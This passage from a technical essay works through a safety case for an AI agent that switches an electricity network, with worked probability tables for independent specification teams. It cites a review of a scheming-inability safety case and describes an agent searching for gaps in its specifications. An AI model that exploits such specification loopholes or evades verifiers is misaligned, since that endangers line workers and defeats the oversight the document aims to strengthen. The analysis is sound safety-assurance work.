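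Separate commissioning addresses the motive. The operator might hire Leeds while its insurer, or the union that represents line workers, hires Bristol. Either would have reasons to look for hazards that the operator might overlook, because an insurer pays for accidents and a union's members suffer them. Either would also bring its own brief and reviewers, which separates two more items in the audit. Leeds and Bristol would still need the operator's data and, to compare their texts, a common world model.

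A regulator could go further and draw the second team at random from an approved pool, at the operator's expense, so that the operator could no longer choose a lenient author. If the regulator drew both teams from a large enough pool, an assessor could also apply the average rate of shared errors among earlier pairs to the new pair.

Outside authors need details of the network that an attacker would also want. Ammann raises a related problem with safety cases that a vendor gives a regulator. The regulator needs good reason to believe that a proof concerns the system in use, and sometimes has to check this without seeing sensitive information. She mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone verify a claim without learning the data behind it, but says that adapting them will take more work. They would help a regulator check a proof, but they wouldn't help an outside author, who has to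 see the network to write a good specification for it.

A regulator's incentives can also bias a specification. The public will blame it for an accident it allowed, but seldom for a power cut caused by an overcautious rule, so authors it appoints may write rules that are too strict. It also shouldn't assess a specification that its own staff wrote. If it can't afford a full second specification for every system, it could commission a short one that covers only the worst outcomes, such as making a power line live while people are working on it. That would spend its money on the rules the operator has the least incentive to make strict.

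## A safety case worked through with the discount

Before the agent may do any switching on the electricity network, the operator must tell the regulator how much confidence the arrangement deserves. To do this, the operator needs a safety case with one top claim, the subclaims it depends on, and evidence for each. Every probability in the example is illustrative.

### From the top claim to the evidence

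A top claim needs clear limits before anyone can attach a probability to it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reviews Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold, such as losses above $1 billion from one incident. They recommend that reviewers also obtain models of the system and its surroundings, and the period for which the claim holds.

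With those limits, the operator's top claim might be that, for twelve months, no switching action by the agent on this network will put a person in contact with a live conductor or cut off a hospital's power.

| Part | What it states | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Any action it accepts meets both specifications in the world model | Tests of the proof checker and a second checker | 0.001 |
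| World model | It predicts every effect of switching that matters for safety | Comparison with operating records | 0.05 |
| Leeds specification | Any action that meets it is safe | Hazard review, red team, known harmful actions | 0.1 |
| Bristol specification | Any action that meets it is safe | The same checks, by other reviewers | 0.1 |
| Side claim: independence | The teams' errors coincide no more often than independent errors would | Access logs, source audit, planted gaps | 0.3 |
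| Side claim: completeness | Nothing else has to be right for the top claim to hold | Review of the control room and backup controller | Not counted |

The completeness side claim covers conditions such as every action reaching the verifier and the backup controller keeping the network safe after a refusal. The totals below assign it zero doubt, though no real assessor could justify that. A doubt of 0.02 would add 0.02 to each total.

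Bloomfield and Rushby require both subclaims to survive review before anyone calculates a probability. Under their method, the operator cannot answer distrust of the Leeds text by relying on the Bristol one, even though the bound on joint doubt needs only one adequate specification. Once a reviewer shows that the Leeds text omits maintenance crews, it also stops reducing the joint doubt, because doubt in it is 1 and the joint doubt equals the doubt in the Bristol text.

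To regain the credit, the operator must get the Leeds specification corrected without merging it with the Bristol one. A reviewer could show the Leeds team a harmful action that its specification permits, without showing them the Bristol rule that blocks it. The Leeds team would then write its own rule.

### The totals

With one team, total doubt is at most the sum of the three doubts:

0.001 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.151

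Multiplying the three confidences would give a doubt of 0.146, so the more conservative sum costs little in an argument this short.

If two teams' errors were independent, the specification term would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and total doubt would be 0.061. But the assessor has 30% doubt that the errors are no worse than independent, and assumes that otherwise the teams always fail together. Littlewood and Povyakalo's bound then gives:

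0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.037

The total is 0.088. Every ten percentage points of doubt about independence add 0.009 to it. If the regulator accepts a total of at most 0.09, the operator can have at most 32% doubt about independence, so 30% leaves almost no margin.

A third team lowers the specification term only to 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.031. No number of teams can bring it below 0.03, because the assessor still allows a 30% chance that the teams all make the same errors. (Extending Littlewood and Povyakalo's bound to three teams is an inference.) If the teams' errors are only mildly dependent, a third team may reduce the risk by more than the operator can claim.

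An audit of the teams' sources may show that the side claim is false. Suppose it finds a 4% chance of a fault in the shared sources that would make every specification inadequate. The joint doubt is then at least 0.04, compared with 0.01 under independence. The assessor should drop the 30% figure and model the shared fault directly.

Each team's doubt is still 0.1, of which 0.04 comes from the shared sources. If those sources are sound, each team therefore has a 6.25% chance of failing for its own reasons, since 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625 = 0.1. If these remaining errors are independent, the specification term for two teams is:

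0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625² = 0.044

The term for three teams is 0.040. If the assessor also has 30% doubt that the remaining errors are independent, the term for two teams rises to 0.061.

Measured results give another check on the 30%. When Nogueira and colleagues combined three AI-written programs by majority vote, they got 43% of the improvement that independence would have brought. For the network, independence would reduce the specification term by 0.09. Getting only 43% of that reduction is equivalent to 57% doubt about independence. It would leave a specification term of 0.061 and a total of 0.112, which the regulator would reject.

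The figure of 0.43 is only indicative. Nogueira and colleagues counted a group as correct only if it passed every test for a problem, which is closer to adequacy than an ordinary failure rate is. The figure may be too pessimistic, because two faulty programs can outvote a correct one, while joint enforcement needs only one adequate specification. It may also be too optimistic, because the programs' authors all worked from a precise description of a contest problem and did not have to think of hazards missing from it.

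| Assumption | Specification term | Total doubt |
|---|---|---|
| One team | 0.100 | 0.151 |
| Two teams, independent errors | 0.010 | 0.061 |
| Two teams, 30% doubt about independence | 0.037 | 0.088 |
| Three teams, 30% doubt about independence | 0.031 | 0.082 |
| Any number of teams, 30% doubt about independence | At least 0.030 | At least 0.081 |
| Two teams, 0.04 from shared sources | 0.044 | 0.095 |
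| Three teams, 0.04 from shared sources | 0.040 | 0.091 |
| Two teams, 0.43 of the independent gain | 0.061 | 0.112 |

### When to stop adding teams

With 30% doubt about independence, adding a second team reduces total doubt by 0.063, and adding a third reduces it by only another 0.0063. Instead of adding the third team, the operator could get the same reduction by lowering doubt about independence from 30% to 23%, or by lowering doubt in the world model by an eighth. At 20% doubt about independence, the specification term with two teams is 0.028, which is lower than any number of teams can reach at 30%.

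Improving the sources that teams share can help even more. If better hazard records halve the chance of a shared fault from 4% to 2%, the term for two teams falls from 0.044 to 0.024. Hiring a third team instead lowers it only to 0.040. The operator should stop adding teams once the same money would remove more doubt elsewhere. In this example, that probably means stopping at two, unless a third would bring sources that the others lack.

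No number of teams can bring confidence in the top claim to 95%, because the world model and verifier alone contribute 0.051 of doubt.

Panels of AI judges show a similar limit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how 1,000 pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Five were equivalent to nearly 2, and no number could be equivalent to more than about 2.6. The average judge was wrong on 32% of the pairs. All nine were wrong on 5.1%, compared with about 0.004% if their errors had been independent, and requiring all nine to approve an answer would not have prevented those shared errors. People also disagree on many of the pairs, so the exact figures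 may not apply to specifications.

Ron and colleagues' programs also show a floor. The worst three-program majority vote still failed 419 tests, the same tests that 16 of the programs had failed individually.

Giving the teams different notations is easier than giving them different sources, and it can help. When Dai and colleagues required a match between two deliberately different notations, the share of accepted specifications that were correct was 12% higher on one set of programming tasks and 43% higher on another than with the best of three simpler methods. The operator could use different notations as an extra precaution, but they would not reveal a hazard that is missing from both teams' documents.

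### Findings that should withdraw the credit

The operator should agree with the regulator beforehand which discoveries would change the figure. Otherwise it will be deciding how serious a finding is while its licence is at stake.

| Finding | What the operator may still claim |
|---|---|
| One team copied from the other's draft | At most the one-team figure, a doubt of 0.151 |
| Staff suspend one specification in an emergency | The one-team figure for that period, using the specification still in force |
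| The audit missed a source that both teams used | A new figure that includes the chance of a fault in that source |
| Both teams miss the same planted hazards | A new figure based on the measured overlap |
| The operator hid other specifications it had commissioned | Nothing until the assessor has examined them all |
| Both specifications permit an action known to be harmful | Nothing until the teams correct them and the assessor reviews the case again |

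Suppose again that Bristol misses 58% of the planted hazards that Leeds misses. If we take that as a rough estimate of how often both specifications are inadequate when one is, the specification term becomes 0.1 × 0.58 = 0.058, and the total becomes 0.109. The test counts individual hazards, not whole specifications, so the assessor should treat 0.109 as a warning that 0.088 is too low, not as a precise replacement.

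If both specifications permit a known harmful action, both are certainly inadequate, and an earlier estimate of 0.037 no longer applies. Similarly, when an objection defeats part of an argument, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* treats every claim above that part as unsupported and any probability attached to those claims as meaningless. Adding a rule against the action to both specifications doesn't restore the earlier estimate, because the assessor has learned that the teams can overlook the same hazard and should be more doubtful that they are independent.

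### Wording the claim

A defensible version might read:

> For the next twelve months, the operator has at least 91% confidence that no switching action the agent carries out on this network will put a person in contact with a live conductor or cut off a hospital. The verifier enforces two specifications written by separate teams. This figure allows for 10% doubt in each specification and 30% doubt that the teams' errors are no worse than independent. With no credit for the second team, confidence is at least 84%. Both figures assume that the verifier sees every action and that the backup controller keeps the network safe after a refusal. They do not apply to an agent with a stronger planner than the one tested. The operator will withdraw both figures if both specifications permit a harmful action.

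The 84% is a backup claim of the kind Strigini defends. It doesn't depend on how the teams' errors are related, so a regulator who rejects the 30% can still use it.

By contrast, this version overclaims:

> Two independent teams have specified safe operation, and a machine-checked proof shows that the agent meets both specifications. The chance that both are wrong is 1%, so the agent is 99% safe.

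The teams may have worked separately, but the 1% also requires their errors to be independent. The statement leaves out the doubt about the world model and the verifier, which is five times as large as the 1%. "99% safe" could also mean that one action in a hundred causes harm, which would be a disaster on a network with hundreds of actions a day.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* uses a weather forecast to explain the difference between a claim and confidence in it. A forecaster may predict sun all day and, based on past forecasts, be 95% confident in the prediction. The 95% measures how far to trust the forecast, not how much of the day will be sunny. A developer can also make a weaker claim that deserves more confidence. The operator might claim that the chance of serious harm in a year is below one in a thousand, rather than that no harm will occur. It would then need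 evidence about how often harm occurs.

### Guidance on confidence for frontier AI

The same 2025 paper applied two methods of combining probabilities to part of a safety case about cyberattacks. To reach 95% confidence in a fragment with seven parts, each part needed about 99.3% confidence. The paper said this would be very hard to achieve and warned that even 95% might be too low for serious risks.

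The network's case looks easier because it lists only three main sources of doubt, each of which stands for a longer argument. If the world model had ten equally doubtful parts, each would need 99.5% confidence to keep the model's total doubt at 5%. An operator could make a case look stronger by dividing it into fewer parts, so the regulator should ask for the argument behind each figure.

The paper also suggests a "confidence-building block", in which two lines of evidence raise confidence in a claim because they depend on sufficiently different mechanisms. This is similar to the credit for a second specification. The paper gives no rule for reducing the credit when the lines of evidence are related, but the 30% doubt about independence provides one.

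For the input probabilities, it proposes a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts estimates a probability over several rounds. It uses language models as the experts, which makes the procedure easier to repeat and inspect. But when all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% if they had been independent. If a panel of models agreed that doubt in the Leeds specification is 10%, their agreement would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent experts.

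Later work is more cautious about giving numbers. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues did not assess overall confidence in DeepMind's case because it still had unresolved objections. They graded the strength of its evidence in words, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, instead of giving point estimates, because the pieces of evidence overlapped and the probabilities would have been highly subjective. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) also gives no confidence figure for its example, a safety case for a company called RobotCorp, because the case was too immature.

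The network's case would need to pass the same test first. If a reviewer has found a harmful action that both texts permit, the operator should correct both texts before discussing whether doubt about their independence is 20% or 30%.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that reviewers identify the weakest parts of a case before they read the developer's assessment. The network's regulator could write down its doubts about each specification and about independence before it sees the operator's figures. If the regulator starts with 60% doubt about independence and the operator with 30%, they can discuss which evidence accounts for the difference.

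Someone must also decide whether to accept the remaining doubt. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes how developers of safety-critical systems document what they have done about each remaining risk, and how a "risk owner" decides whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it. For the network, a named person would have to accept 8.8% doubt or pay for a better world model.

### When the agent searches for gaps

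An action that meets an adequate specification is safe no matter how the agent found it, so the bound on joint doubt still holds when the agent searches for plans. But the assessor may have estimated the doubts from evidence about ordinary operation. Suppose both specifications share a gap that affects one request in 100,000. A test with 1,000 typical requests would miss it 99% of the time, but an agent looking for cheaper plans might find it in its first week.

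The world model has the same weakness. Its accuracy on past operations is little evidence that it will be accurate in unusual states of the network, and the agent's best-scoring plan may lead to such a state. Each doubt should therefore cover every situation the agent could bring about, not an average over past requests. An assessor who makes that change might raise the 0.1 and the 0.05 considerably, and no formula for combining doubts can provide the new values.

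A search also makes a wrong argument more dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby's formula, which adds the risk if the argument is right to the risk if it is wrong, each weighted by its probability, can show by how much. Suppose the yearly chance of a fatal accident is one in a million if the argument is right and one in a thousand if it is wrong. With a doubt of 0.088, the overall chance is about one in 11,000. If the doubt stays the same but the agent searches well enough to turn a wrong argument into a fatal accident half the time, the overall chance rises to about one in 23.

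If the operator has a planner attack both specifications in simulation, the operator should report the result beside the confidence figure. A failed attack is evidence only about that planner and that simulator, so the operator would have to repeat the test after upgrading the agent.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes a similar problem with new kinds of cyberattack, because nobody can properly assess the risk of an attack that nobody can yet describe. It suggests putting more emphasis on resilience. On the network, crews could connect an isolated line to earth on both sides of where they work, so that protective equipment quickly cuts the power if the line becomes live. This would reduce the harm from a wrong specification, whether the agent used a breaker, a household battery or something neither team had considered.
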